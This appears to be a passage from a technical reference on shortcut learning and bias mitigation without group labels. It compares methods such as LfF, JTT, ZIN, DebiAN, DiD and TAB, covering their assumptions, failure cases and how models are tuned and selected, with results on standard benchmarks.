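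The last row of the table shows the result of changing the labels. Zhou and colleagues took the tweets in African American English that annotators had marked as toxic and had GPT-3, a large language model, translate them into the English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. They relabeled 954 of 8,260 tweets this way. Relabeling reduced both false positives and the difference between Black and white authors more than any of the automatic correction methods.

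### When the labels themselves discriminate

Error-based weights cannot do the same, because errors are measured against the given labels, even when those labels are wrong. Suppose a classifier cannot tell apart 100 harmless tweets in African American English, and annotators have wrongly marked 20 of them as toxic. An ordinary model trained on these tweets estimates a 20% chance of toxicity for each and correctly flags none of them. JTT counts the 20 mislabeled tweets as the model's errors. If it upweights them by a factor of 20, they have a total weight of 400, compared with 80 for the correctly labeled tweets. The second model then estimates an 83% chance of toxicity and flags all 100 tweets.

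If annotators had marked 60 of the tweets as toxic, the first model would flag all 100, and its 40 errors would be the tweets with correct labels. Upweighting those 40 would lower the estimated probability of toxicity to 7%, so the second model would flag none. Upweighting favours whichever label is less common among similar examples, whether or not it is right.

Random labelling errors harm some methods more than others. Lahoti and colleagues flipped a share of the labels in the Adult dataset at random and tested the models on correct labels. Both ARL and an earlier method that upweights the highest losses became less accurate for women. Once more than 20% of the labels were wrong, the earlier method deteriorated much faster, because it was set to concentrate on the worst 20% of the data. ARL held up better because its simple adversary could not find a pattern in random errors.

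Discrimination, however, follows a pattern. If prejudiced managers had rejected most of the qualified women in one profession, a simple rule based on the features and the label could identify those cases. A learner that correctly rated the women as qualified would have a high loss on them, and ARL's adversary would raise their weights until the learner reproduced the managers' decisions.

Biased labels also distort evaluation. If the test labels contained the same 20 errors, a model that correctly flagged none of the 100 harmless tweets would score only 80% on them. Selecting models by worst-group accuracy can then favour those that copy the annotators' prejudice. Zhou and colleagues point out that biased test labels make their own models' F1 scores unreliable, including the small drop after relabelling.

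Correcting the labels requires information from outside the data. Jiang and Nachum's label bias correction, for example, relies on group membership and an assumption about how the prejudice arose. Zhou and colleagues assume that a tweet and its translation are equally toxic. When they checked 50 of the changed labels by hand, they agreed with 84%. They warn against using the procedure in practice, since GPT-3 was probably trained on few varieties of African American English and can introduce toxic language of its own. They recommend having people who speak the dialect label the tweets instead.

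## What happens when the bias is not a simple shortcut?

Upweighting a model's errors reproduces prejudiced labels because it treats every example that contradicts the first model as useful evidence. This is one half of the assumption behind LfF, JTT and the methods that followed them. The full assumption is:

1. Whatever the first model learns most readily is something the final classifier should not rely on.
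2. The examples that contradict it show what the classifier should rely on instead.

In Colored MNIST, colour is by design easier to learn than digits and irrelevant to the task, so a zero in an unusual colour is still a zero.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of Nam and colleagues' LfF paper, one reviewer objected to how the submission presented the method: "LfF does use human knowledge; please do not claim that it doesn't." A network learns colour faster than digits, regardless of which one the developer wants it to learn. So to use LfF for reading digits, the developer must know that colour is unwanted and that the network will learn it first. The reviewer pointed out that the submission had criticized earlier methods for needing this same sort of knowledge.

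In the published version, Nam and colleagues concede the point but argue that the knowledge takes little effort to get, because a developer only has to answer one yes-or-no question, whether the bias in the data behaves like the biases studied in the paper, and does not have to label any examples. The reviewer accepted this. The meta-review, which summarizes the decision on the paper, still calls LfF "the first successful unsupervised method".

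The question can be hard to answer in advance. The same reviewer had asked what makes an attribute quick to learn, and after the authors' reply still found only loose descriptions such as "local patterns" and "high-level concepts". Another reviewer doubted that ease of learning was the right explanation and suspected that networks favour texture and colour over shape. This reviewer also noted that a bias might do harm only with some architectures or lengths of training.

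### One dataset, two tasks

A method that receives only inputs and labels needs some such assumption. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a small example. Each image shows one of two digits in one of two colours, and each digit and each colour corresponds to one of the two labels. The training data have the following composition.

| Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label | Share of images |
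|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Two different processes could have produced these data. In both, the images come equally from two environments, such as two hospitals or two cameras, and nobody recorded which environment each image came from.

- **Shape is the intended feature.** It determines the label with 75% reliability in both environments. The colour then follows the label, with 80% reliability in one environment and 90% in the other.
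- **Colour is the intended feature.** It determines the label with 85% reliability in both environments. The shape then follows the label, with 80% reliability in one environment and 70% in the other.

Averaged over the environments, both processes give the same table, with shape matching the label 75% of the time and colour matching it 85% of the time. Any dataset is therefore equally likely under either process. The model a learning method returns depends only on the dataset, so it is the same whichever process produced the data.

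Now suppose that, in use, the unintended feature matches the label only 10% of the time. Consider a model that gives the obvious answer when shape and colour agree, and follows shape in a share $s$ of the cases where they disagree. Its accuracy is

$$0.10 + 0.65\,s \ \text{ if shape is intended}, \qquad 0.85 - 0.75\,s \ \text{ if colour is intended}.$$

A model that always follows shape gets 75% on the first task and 10% on the second, while one that always follows colour gets 10% and 85%. No compromise between the two gets more than about 45% on both tasks.

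Lin, Tan and colleagues ran this test with real networks. They included EIIL, a related method that uses a biased ERM model to divide the training data into environments and then looks for features that work equally well in each. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for the same kind of feature but receives the true environments.

| Method | Environment labels | Accuracy, shape intended | Accuracy, colour intended |
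|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the intended feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

The first three methods follow the calculation closely. LfF's 21.2% on the first task corresponds to $s = 0.17$, which predicts 72% on the second. EIIL's 67.2% corresponds to $s = 0.88$, which predicts 19%. EIIL corrects the reliance on colour much more than LfF does, so it does much worse when colour is the right feature. IRM succeeds on both tasks because the environment labels show which of the two relationships is stable.

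The problem extends beyond this example. Lin, Tan and colleagues prove that, for any such mixture of environments, another process produces the same inputs and labels but has different intended features, including some that were previously misleading. Methods without group labels can still work, but only if they build in an assumption that is true of the data, and that assumption cannot be confirmed from the data. According to the researchers, LfF, JTT and EIIL assume that the first model relies heavily or completely on the misleading feature.

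Their own method, ZIN, replaces the assumption with additional information about each example, such as the time or place of recording. A small network uses this information to divide the data into environments, choosing the division that best exposes unstable features. The information must not help predict the label once the intended features are known, and for every misleading feature it must allow a division in which that feature's relationship to the label changes between environments.

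One test of ZIN used smile detection in CelebA, with gender as the bias attribute. Given seven other annotations, including age and eyeglasses, ZIN reached 67.3% accuracy in the worst test environment, compared with 47.6% for ERM. With only one annotation, it did not improve on ERM. IRM reached 75.0% using the gender labels, while LfF scored below ERM, at 44.4%.

### When the easiest feature belongs to the task

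The first part of the assumption fails if the easiest feature is legitimate. In the experiment above, LfF lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 74.2% when colour was the intended feature. Age played a similar role in predicting heart disease. It carried real information about risk, and LfF did much worse than ordinary training.

An easy feature is often partly legitimate. Lin, Tan and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognize types of land cover, such as grassland, from satellite data recorded outside Africa. Compared with ERM, LfF raised accuracy in Africa from 58.3% to 61.7%, but lowered it from 75.9% to 66.2% on new data from the training regions. The features that LfF discouraged were evidently useful in those regions, so a developer would have to decide whether the gain in Africa was worth the loss. ZIN, when it used each location's latitude and longitude to divide the data, was more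 accurate than LfF both in Africa (66.1%) and in the training regions (72.2%).

LfF did worse than ordinary training in a test of scene recognition. Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, trained networks on ten kinds of scene from one photograph collection, Places, and tested them on another, LSUN. LfF's accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 79.3% for ordinary training, even though the change of collection should favor a model that avoids the peculiarities of its training data.

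Changing the weighting formula cannot fix this, because the weights contain no information about what the developer wants. Nam and colleagues' yes-or-no question implies that the remedy is to leave such a dataset alone.

### A bias as hard to learn as the task

LfF's weights depend on the first model learning the bias attribute faster than the target. If the two are equally hard to learn, the model learns both at once, and its losses on aligned and conflicting examples fall together. The weights then do little to distinguish conflicting examples from aligned ones.

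The experiment with shape and colour suggests that a bias can do harm even when it is no easier to learn than the target. In Nam and colleagues' terms, such a bias should be benign, so the missing signal would not matter. Colour is easier to learn than shape, but when colour was the intended feature, its correlation with shape still lowered the score of ordinary training by 5 points (80.1%, compared with 85.0% for a model trained on colour alone). LfF scored another 6 points lower.

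Nam and colleagues tested LfF on two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10, each at four levels of corruption. LfF gained between 15 and 21 points over ordinary training at every level on both versions. But even the mildest corruption remained a powerful shortcut, so the experiment does not test a bias that is as hard to learn as the task.

In *Partition-and-Debias*, Li, Vo and Nakayama (2023) trained a network to recognize digits in Biased MNIST, where seven other attributes, such as the digit's colour, position and size, each match the digit in 95% of cases. They then froze the network and measured how well simple classifiers could recover each attribute from its features. In the last of the network's four blocks, six of the seven bias attributes were easier to recover than the digit, but the colour of the background texture was not. Ease of recovery is only a rough indication of learning speed,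 but the result suggests that a single dataset can contain some biases that are learned faster than the target and others that are not.

### Several shortcuts at once

Biased MNIST also raises a different problem, because a model that gives up one shortcut can turn to another. Li (2023) calls this *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes the next pop up. The paper introduces UrbanCars, the dataset on which LfF did much worse than JTT. UrbanCars has 8,000 training images, split equally between two types of car (Li, 2023, supplement). The paper also reports that nearly every modern vision model uses watermarks as a shortcut on ImageNet. Even large models and methods designed to combat shortcuts had difficulty when several shortcuts were present.

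Li, Hoogs and Xu show how this happens to LfF. In their Multi-Color MNIST, the left and right halves of the background have separate colours. The left colour matches the digit in 99% of the training images and the right colour in 95%. The table gives each method's test accuracy for every combination of matching and non-matching colours, including that of their own method, Debiasing Alternate Networks (DebiAN).

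| Left colour | Right colour | ERM | LfF | DebiAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Aligned | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Aligned | Conflicting | 97.1% | 4.7% | 95.6% |
| Conflicting | Aligned | 27.5% | 98.6% | 76.5% |
| Conflicting | Conflicting | 5.2% | 5.1% | 16.0% |
| Average | | 57.4% | 52.0% | 72.0% |

The ERM model relies mainly on the left colour. LfF removes this reliance almost completely, but its model classifies images by the right colour instead and is wrong about 95% of the time when that colour is misleading.

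The weights explain the switch. LfF's biased model learns the left colour, so images with an unusual left colour get high weights. If the two colours vary independently, 95% of those images still have the usual right colour. After reweighting, the left colour is no longer a useful guide, but the right colour is as reliable as before. Only 0.05% of the training images have unusual colours on both sides. Measurements during training support this account, since LfF's biased model distinguished perfectly between usual and unusual left colours but did no better than chance on the right colour.

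#### DebiAN

DebiAN defines a bias without reference to how easy it is to learn. It looks for a violation of equal opportunity, meaning a difference in true-positive rates between two groups, and it searches for the groups itself. Two networks train in alternation:

1. The discoverer takes images of one class and assigns each a probability of belonging to group 1 or group 0. It minimizes $-\log|\bar{P}_1 - \bar{P}_0|$, where $\bar{P}_1$ and $\bar{P}_0$ are the average probabilities that the classifier gives to the correct class in the two groups. This makes the difference between the groups as large as possible. A second term in the loss penalizes groups of unequal size.
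2. The classifier trains with cross entropy, multiplying each image's loss by 1 plus the probability that the image belongs to the group with the worse predictions.

If the classifier drops one shortcut and picks up another, DebiAN's discoverer can detect the new one, whereas LfF trains its biased model without using the debiased one. On Multi-Color MNIST, the discoverer detected both colours early in training. On CelebA, where a gender classifier can rely on lipstick, DebiAN raised worst-group accuracy from 53.9% to 61.7%, compared with 55.3% for LfF. On the scene photographs, DebiAN reached 80.0%, avoiding the accuracy losses seen with LfF.

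DebiAN's improvement is incomplete, since it still scores only 16.0% on images with two misleading colours. It receives only inputs and labels, so the impossibility argument applies to it too. Its discoverer separated bedrooms with large beds from bedrooms with twin beds, and indoor restaurants from outdoor ones. A developer would probably want equal accuracy on these groups, but the discoverer could just as well separate clear photographs from blurred ones. Li, Vo and Nakayama argue that, in theory, DebiAN can remove only one dominant bias with two values.

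#### Partition-and-Debias

Several biases often occur together in CelebA. When the task is to tell young people from old ones, being female, being marked as attractive and wearing lipstick are all correlated with being young. Of the young people in the dataset, 44% have all three attributes.

Their method, Partition-and-Debias, rests on a second finding from the experiment with Biased MNIST. Texture was easiest to recover from the first block of the network, position and size from the last, and the remaining attributes from the third. The method therefore looks for biases at every depth:

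1. Two networks process each image, one to extract target features and one to extract bias features.
2. After each of the four blocks, a pair of classifiers works as a small version of LfF. The bias classifier trains with GCE, and its losses determine the weights for the debiased classifier. A penalty encourages the bias classifiers at neighbouring depths to make different predictions.
3. In a later stage, the method combines one image's target features with another image's bias features, and trains the debiased classifiers to keep their predictions when only the bias features change.
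4. A final module combines the four debiased predictions.

The paper's formula for the weights has the debiased classifier's loss in the numerator, which would give conflicting examples low weights. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes the opposite weighting and cites LfF as its model. Li, Vo and Nakayama report better results than earlier methods on existing and newly built datasets. But they still use GCE to find the biases, so at each depth they assume the bias is easier to learn than the target.

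#### Sebra

Sebra, a method by Kappiyath and colleagues, builds on the order in which a network learns. Suppose most cows in a dataset stand on grass in daylight and most camels in the desert at night. A network first learns to tell grass from sand. If we remove the examples it has already learned, it next learns to tell daylight from night. It learns what the animals look like only after we remove the examples it learned from the lighting too. Sebra automatically removes examples as the network learns them and ranks each one by the epoch in which it was learned.

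While ranking, Sebra also gives more weight to examples that are already easy, so that the network learns one attribute at a time. Minimizing its objective with respect to the weight $u$ of an example with cross entropy $L$ and correct-class probability $p$ gives

$$u = e^{-L/\beta} = p^{1/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is a setting. This is the factor by which GCE multiplies the cross-entropy gradient, with $q = 1/\beta$. Sebra's ranking model is therefore close to LfF's biased model, except that it stops training on an example once it has learned it.

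Sebra trains the final classifier by contrastive learning, which pulls the features of some pairs of images together and pushes those of other pairs apart. It pulls each image towards images with a higher rank, which should contain fewer shortcuts, and pushes it away from images with the same rank. On both UrbanCars and CelebA, Kappiyath and colleagues report an average improvement of 10% over earlier methods that don't use group labels.

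Sebra handles multiple shortcuts by relying more heavily on the original assumption. Throughout the ranking, the fewer misleading cues an example has, the harder it must be to learn. A photograph that is hard to learn for another reason, such as poor focus, also gets a high rank.

Other approaches again require people to know something about the biases in advance. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, argue that methods based on training dynamics can find one dominant bias but cannot separate several. Their method trains a separate network to recognize each known bias attribute, then penalizes the classifier for sensitivity to what those networks have learned. It needs labels for all of these attributes during training. According to Dwivedi and colleagues, Last Layer Ensemble, which Li proposes for the Whac-A-Mole problem, uses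 image alterations designed for particular types of shortcut. A developer must therefore know which types to expect.

### Weak and rare biases

The usual test datasets also differ from ordinary data in how strong and how common their biases are. Kuang and colleagues measure the two separately. The magnitude of the bias for a value $a$ of the bias attribute $b$ is

$$\rho_a = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y)\,\|\,P(y \mid b = a)\big),$$

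where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero if the value $a$ reveals nothing about the target $y$. The prevalence of the bias is the share of examples whose value has a magnitude above some threshold.

In the invented hair-colour data at the start of this reference, 15% of all people are blond, compared with 2.4% of men and 24% of women. The magnitude is 0.16 for men and 0.02 for women. With a threshold of 0.1, only the value "man" counts as biased, so the prevalence is the share of men, 41%. In Colored MNIST with 99% aligned images, every colour has a magnitude of about 3.8, so the prevalence is 100%.

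Kuang and colleagues computed the prevalence for two datasets that nobody had designed to be biased. In COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, skateboards appear mostly with men. In COMPAS, race is correlated with the risk level assigned to defendants. At the same threshold of 0.1, the prevalence was 8% in COCO and 15% in COMPAS, compared with 100% in the benchmarks. They also proved that very high prevalence requires the classes and the attribute values to be about equally common. For example, if 59% of people are women and 15% are blond, being a woman cannot be a strong sign of blond hair.

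If the prevalence is low, most examples are neither aligned nor conflicting. Kuang and colleagues call these examples bias-neutral. They offer the biased model no shortcut, so it learns the actual task from them and its loss on them becomes small. LfF then gives them low weights, although they are the best examples for learning the task.

Kuang and colleagues built versions of Colored MNIST with different kinds of bias to measure the effect. The table gives accuracy on balanced test data. BiasEnsemble, described earlier, filters the biased model's training data. Kuang and colleagues propose Debias in Destruction (DiD) as a remedy.

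| Bias in the training data | ERM | LfF | LfF with BiasEnsemble | LfF with DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 84.1% | 93.2% |
| Weak and rare | 91.7% | 69.7% | 83.5% | 91.1% |
| Strong but rare | 89.8% | 63.3% | 82.3% | 89.1% |
| Strong and common | 53.4% | 64.6% | 67.6% | 68.0% |

LfF improves on ordinary training only in the last row. In the other three, it is 22 to 27 points worse. LfF does not help on conflicting images either. With a strong but rare bias, its accuracy on them was 58.0%, compared with 85.2% for ERM. The first row shows how LfF performs with unbiased training data, which a NeurIPS reviewer had asked about.

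DiD destroys the target feature in the biased model's inputs. If the task is to recognize shapes, DiD cuts each image into patches and shuffles them, which leaves colours and textures largely intact. For text, it shuffles the words. The biased model can then learn little except the shortcut, and its loss on neutral examples stays high.

This removes most of the damage, but on average it does not make LfF better than ordinary training when the bias is weak or rare. It helps most on conflicting images under a strong but rare bias, where LfF with DiD reached 90.6%. Kuang and colleagues also combined DiD with JTT, which raised worst-group accuracy from 73.1% to 81.6% on CelebA, from 59.5% to 65.9% on CivilComments, and from 73.0% to 75.7% on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI result is slightly below the 76.4% of ordinary training.

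DiD works because the developer knows that shuffling destroys the target. For a classifier of textures or colours, shuffling would instead leave the target intact and destroy any shortcut based on shape. Knowledge about the target is easier to get than knowledge about the bias, since developers usually know what they want the classifier to recognize.

### No conflicting examples

At the opposite extreme, every training example may follow the shortcut. Trained on a version of Colored MNIST like this, LfF got only about 1% of the conflicting test images right. Nam and colleagues say real applications do have conflicting examples.

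BiasEdit, the method of Seo and colleagues, creates the missing examples with an image editor:

1. A vision-language model lists keywords for each training image.
2. For each class, BiasEdit considers the keywords that make the class more likely, and selects the one with the highest mutual information, which measures how much the keyword reduces uncertainty about the class. It skips keywords that name the class itself.
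3. An image editor that follows written instructions changes each image in two ways. If "woman" is the selected keyword for the class "young", it turns a young woman into a young man, and also into an old woman.
4. The classifier trains on the original and the edited images together.

Selecting keywords by mutual information avoids picking rare coincidences. Suppose 1,000 images are evenly divided between young and old people. A keyword that appears in only one image, of a young person, predicts the class perfectly where it appears, but its mutual information with the class is only 0.001 bits. If "woman" applies to 95% of the young people and 5% of the old, its mutual information is 0.71 bits.

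Seo and colleagues report that BiasEdit remains effective even if all the training images are bias-aligned. This does not contradict the impossibility argument, because the method uses more information than the inputs and labels. In a dataset where all young people are women and all old people are men, "young" and "woman" describe exactly the same images. BiasEdit can tell them apart only because it is given the class name "young" and uses a vision-language model and an editor that learned the meanings of the words from other data.

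The class name is not always enough to distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate feature. For the class "old", the keyword with the highest mutual information could be "grey hair" or "wrinkles", and BiasEdit would then try to remove a legitimate sign of age. BiasEdit also selects only one keyword per class, so a second shortcut could remain.

### Random labelling errors

The second part of the assumption fails when an example contradicts the first model because the example is mislabeled. Networks learn both mislabeled and bias-conflicting examples late, so the two are easy to confuse.

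Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images in two equally common classes, 100 of the images conflict with the bias, and annotators mislabel 2% of images at random. A model that uses only the shortcut misclassifies the 98 conflicting images with correct labels, and it also appears to misclassify the 198 aligned images with wrong labels. Two-thirds of its apparent errors are therefore labelling mistakes. If upweighting gives these errors half of the total weight, which would be the right share for a clean dataset, the wrong labels' share of the weight rises from 2% to 33%. Even if labelling mistakes are as rare as conflicting images, they make up half of the apparent errors.

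LfF has a partial safeguard that JTT lacks, because its weight also depends on the debiased model. Suppose the biased model gives an image's recorded label a probability of 0.01. If the image conflicts with the bias and the debiased model has learned to recognize it, giving the label a probability of 0.9, the weight is 0.98. If the label is wrong and the debiased model gives it a probability of 0.1, the weight is 0.67. This is still far more than an aligned image receives, and the weight rises further if the debiased model starts to memorize the wrong label.

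Nam and colleagues did not test LfF on data with labelling errors. The closest experiment is the one with shape and colour, where a quarter of the labels contradict the shape and LfF reached only 21.2% when shape was the intended feature. However, the colour in that experiment matched the recorded label even when that label was wrong, so labelling errors did not look like conflicting examples and only made shape a less reliable predictor of the label than colour. The tests with random labelling errors in the Adult income data are more direct evidence, because a method that upweights the highest losses deteriorated much faster there than ARL did.

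### Conditions and expected behaviour

| Condition | Expected behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One strong, common bias that is easy to learn, with some conflicting examples and correct labels | Clear improvement | LfF raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 50% to 74% (Nam and colleagues) |
| The easiest feature is legitimate | Loss of accuracy | With colour as the intended feature, accuracy fell from 80% to 74% with LfF and to 18% with EIIL (Lin, Tan and colleagues) |
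| The bias is as hard to learn as the task | Weights with little information | Indirect: a harder bias cost ERM 5 points, and LfF did not recover them (Lin, Tan and colleagues) |
| Several shortcuts | Removal of the strongest and reliance on the next | LfF scored 5% when only the second colour was misleading, compared with 97% for ERM (Li, Hoogs and Xu) |
| Weak, rare or absent bias | Neglect of neutral examples, with results below ERM | LfF lost 22 to 27 points on Colored MNIST (Kuang and colleagues) |
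| No conflicting examples | Almost no correction in the clearest case | LfF scored about 1% on conflicting images in Colored MNIST (Seo and colleagues) |
| Random labelling errors | High weights for wrong labels | A method that upweights the highest losses deteriorated on the Adult data; no direct test of LfF |

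## How can such a method be tuned and tested without group labels?

JTT needs no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used them in a validation set to choose when to stop training the first model and how much to upweight the examples it misclassified. This practice is still common. According to *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), all the methods it compares use group information to select the final model, even those designed to work without it.

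### What the validation labels contribute

Liu and colleagues also tuned three methods by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
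| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

When tuned without group labels, all three methods did worse than ordinary training, which scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. The comparison slightly favours ordinary training because Liu and colleagues had tuned it with group labels.

Tuning matters because JTT's worst-group accuracy depends on how long its first model trains. On Waterbirds, this accuracy was high after 40 to 60 epochs and lower after much less or much more training. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to longer training and a weaker penalty on large parameters, which makes it easier for a network to memorize the conflicting examples.

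A few labels can be enough for tuning. On Waterbirds, JTT reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, as good as with the full 1,199, but fell to 76.0% with about 60. If waterbirds are as common in the validation set as in the training data, 60 images include only about seven waterbirds on land. On CelebA, JTT reached 82.2% with 993 images, although a sample of that size contains only about nine blond men. Nine photographs may be enough to tell a good setting from a very bad one, but they are too few to measure accuracy precisely. If the true value is 80%, the standard error is 13 points.

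### Why average accuracy selects the shortcut

Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, give two reasons why average validation accuracy can favor a biased model. First, validation data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same correlation, so a model that uses the shortcut scores well on both. Second, average accuracy can fall while a model is becoming less biased. When they trained a network on Waterbirds, accuracy on conflicting validation images kept rising for a period while accuracy on aligned images temporarily fell. Average accuracy fell too, because most images are aligned. A developer who stops training when average accuracy drops will therefore keep an earlier, more biased model.

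They measure the damage by the price of unawareness:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{best worst-group test accuracy among all settings tried}}{\text{worst-group test accuracy of the setting with the best average validation accuracy}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the lack of group labels did not hurt performance. The ratio for LfF was 1.32 on Waterbirds and 1.68 on CelebA, and for JTT it was 1.36 and 1.25. For ordinary training it was at most 1.03 on these datasets, since none of its settings did much better on the worst group.

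Selecting settings by average accuracy was even worse than choosing them at random. JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds averaged 49.6% across all the settings tried, but was only 44.5% with the setting chosen by average accuracy. The same was true of both LfF and JTT on all three photo datasets with a known bias (Waterbirds, CelebA and BAR, where the worst class stood in for the worst group).

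### Worst-class accuracy

A better criterion is accuracy on the class the model handles worst, which requires only the ordinary labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Change is Hard*, a comparison of 20 methods on 12 datasets that involved training more than 10,000 models. The next table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule for stopping training lost, compared with stopping when worst-group accuracy was highest.

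| Stopping rule | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | Average over six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Accuracy averaged over classes | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| AUC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Average accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 15.0 |

The invented hair-colour classifier from the beginning shows why this works. Correcting all 70 errors on blond men raises average accuracy by 0.7 points, but it raises accuracy on the blond class by 4.7 points, from 81.3% to 86.0%. The second gain is larger because the worst group belongs to a rare class. Even so, a model could misclassify every blond man and still get 93% of the blond class right, because most blond people in the example are women.

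Selecting models by worst-class accuracy can fail completely if the classes are equally common and equally biased. Suppose 99% of the validation examples in each of two classes are aligned. A model that uses only the shortcut scores 99% on both classes, while one that gets 95% of every group right scores 95%, so the rule selects the shortcut model. Colored MNIST has this structure, but Yang and colleagues did not include it. The rule has nevertheless become popular. For example, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses it for comparisons without group labels.

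### A biased model in place of the labels

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, use a biased model to approximate the missing groups in the validation set. Their method, unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA), works as follows:

1. Train a network on the images by self-supervised learning.
2. Freeze it and train a linear classifier on its features to predict the target. This is the biased model.
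3. Sort the validation images into cells according to their true class and the class that the biased model predicts.
4. Measure the debiased model's accuracy in each cell, and select settings by the average over all cells or by the lowest value.

With $K$ classes, the average version is

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{K}\mathrm{Acc}(y, b),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(y,b)$ is the accuracy on images of class $y$ that the biased model assigns to class $b$. If the biased model made the same errors as the invented hair-colour classifier, the cell of blond people it calls "not blond" would contain 70 men and 210 women. Men would make up 25% of this cell, compared with 7% of all blond people, so a failure on blond men would weigh more heavily.

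The self-supervised features matter because a network trained end to end on the labels may fit the training set completely. Its predictions are then of little use for identifying the bias, and the criterion approaches ordinary accuracy. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting images, the criterion's correlation with unbiased test accuracy was 0.82 with the self-supervised model and 0.69 with the end-to-end one.

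The debiased model starts from the same pretrained network and trains with a form of logit correction based on the biased model's predictions. Without group labels, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. This equals JTT's result with labels on Waterbirds and exceeds it on CelebA, though the CelebA result varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Because the cells depend on the biased model's errors, this selection method presumably shares the weakness of error-based weights. If most of those errors come from mislabeled examples, the criterion favors models that reproduce the wrong labels.

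Validation labels can't help if a group is missing from the data. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this with photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects. The task was to recognize each object's shape, and each shape appeared in only three of six colours during training and validation, but in all six during testing. Ordinary training scored 47.7%, JTT 48.9%, Group DRO 46.0% and uLA 80.5%. They attribute uLA's advantage in this test to self-supervised pretraining, because its biased model did not identify the colours well.

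*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that accuracy averaged over the validation groups was often a poor guide to test performance, and a worse one when the estimated group labels were inaccurate.

### Removing the settings

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoid the selection problem by designing a method with no settings of its own, called Targeted Augmentations for Bias mitigation (TAB):

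1. Train an ordinary network and record the loss on every training example after each epoch.
2. Within each class, divide the examples into two clusters with similar loss histories.
3. Repeat randomly chosen examples from the smaller cluster until both clusters are the same size.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

Using each example's full loss history removes the need to choose a stopping epoch, because the history shows which examples had a high loss for longer, even after the network has memorized them.

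The next table shows worst-group accuracy when the other methods are tuned for average validation accuracy. For CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species with no known bias, it shows worst-class accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | LfF | JTT | TAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 98% aligned | 47.0% | 48.5% | 57.2% | 63.3% |
| Waterbirds | 44.9% | 51.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| CelebA | 34.8% | 40.0% | 37.8% | 40.0% |
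| CUB | 16.7% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 18.9% |

TAB is the best or joint best in every row, but it still misclassifies 60% of the worst group in CelebA. Its smaller clusters contained only 41% of CelebA's conflicting images, and repeating those clusters raised the conflicting share of the training data from 0.8% to only 9.4%. All the CelebA figures come from a small network trained on 15% of the training set, so they aren't comparable with the published results of tuned methods.

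TAB does relatively little harm when there is no bias to correct. On CUB, its average accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 74.8% for ordinary training and 69.9% for JTT. A single run of TAB takes up to two and a half times as long as ordinary training, but trying all of JTT's settings on Colored MNIST took almost 15 times as long as TAB.

Other methods also depend less on validation labels than LfF and JTT do. Zheng and colleagues list results for BAM, which upweights the examples that a deliberately biased model misclassifies. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.2% with validation labels and 89.1% without, and on CelebA it was 83.5% with them and 80.1% without.

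### Many methods under the same conditions

Yang and colleagues ran each method with 16 random combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest worst-class accuracy. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy. Classifier retraining, the last method in the table, trains an ordinary network and then retrains its final layer with every class equally represented.

| Dataset | ERM | LfF | JTT | Classifier retraining |
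|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 75.0% | 71.2% | 76.3% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 53.0% | 48.3% | 69.6% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 42.2% | 51.0% | 67.8% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 57.3% | 65.1% | 65.4% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 13.7% | 60.4% | 74.6% |
| Average over all 12 datasets | 59.9% | 52.9% | 60.1% | 66.1% |

LfF had the lowest average of the 17 methods in the main results and beat ordinary training on only two of the 12 datasets. JTT beat ordinary training on seven, but their averages were almost the same. Balancing the classes, which requires neither a biased model nor group labels, helped more than either method. Much of the gain available without group labels may therefore come from correcting class imbalance.

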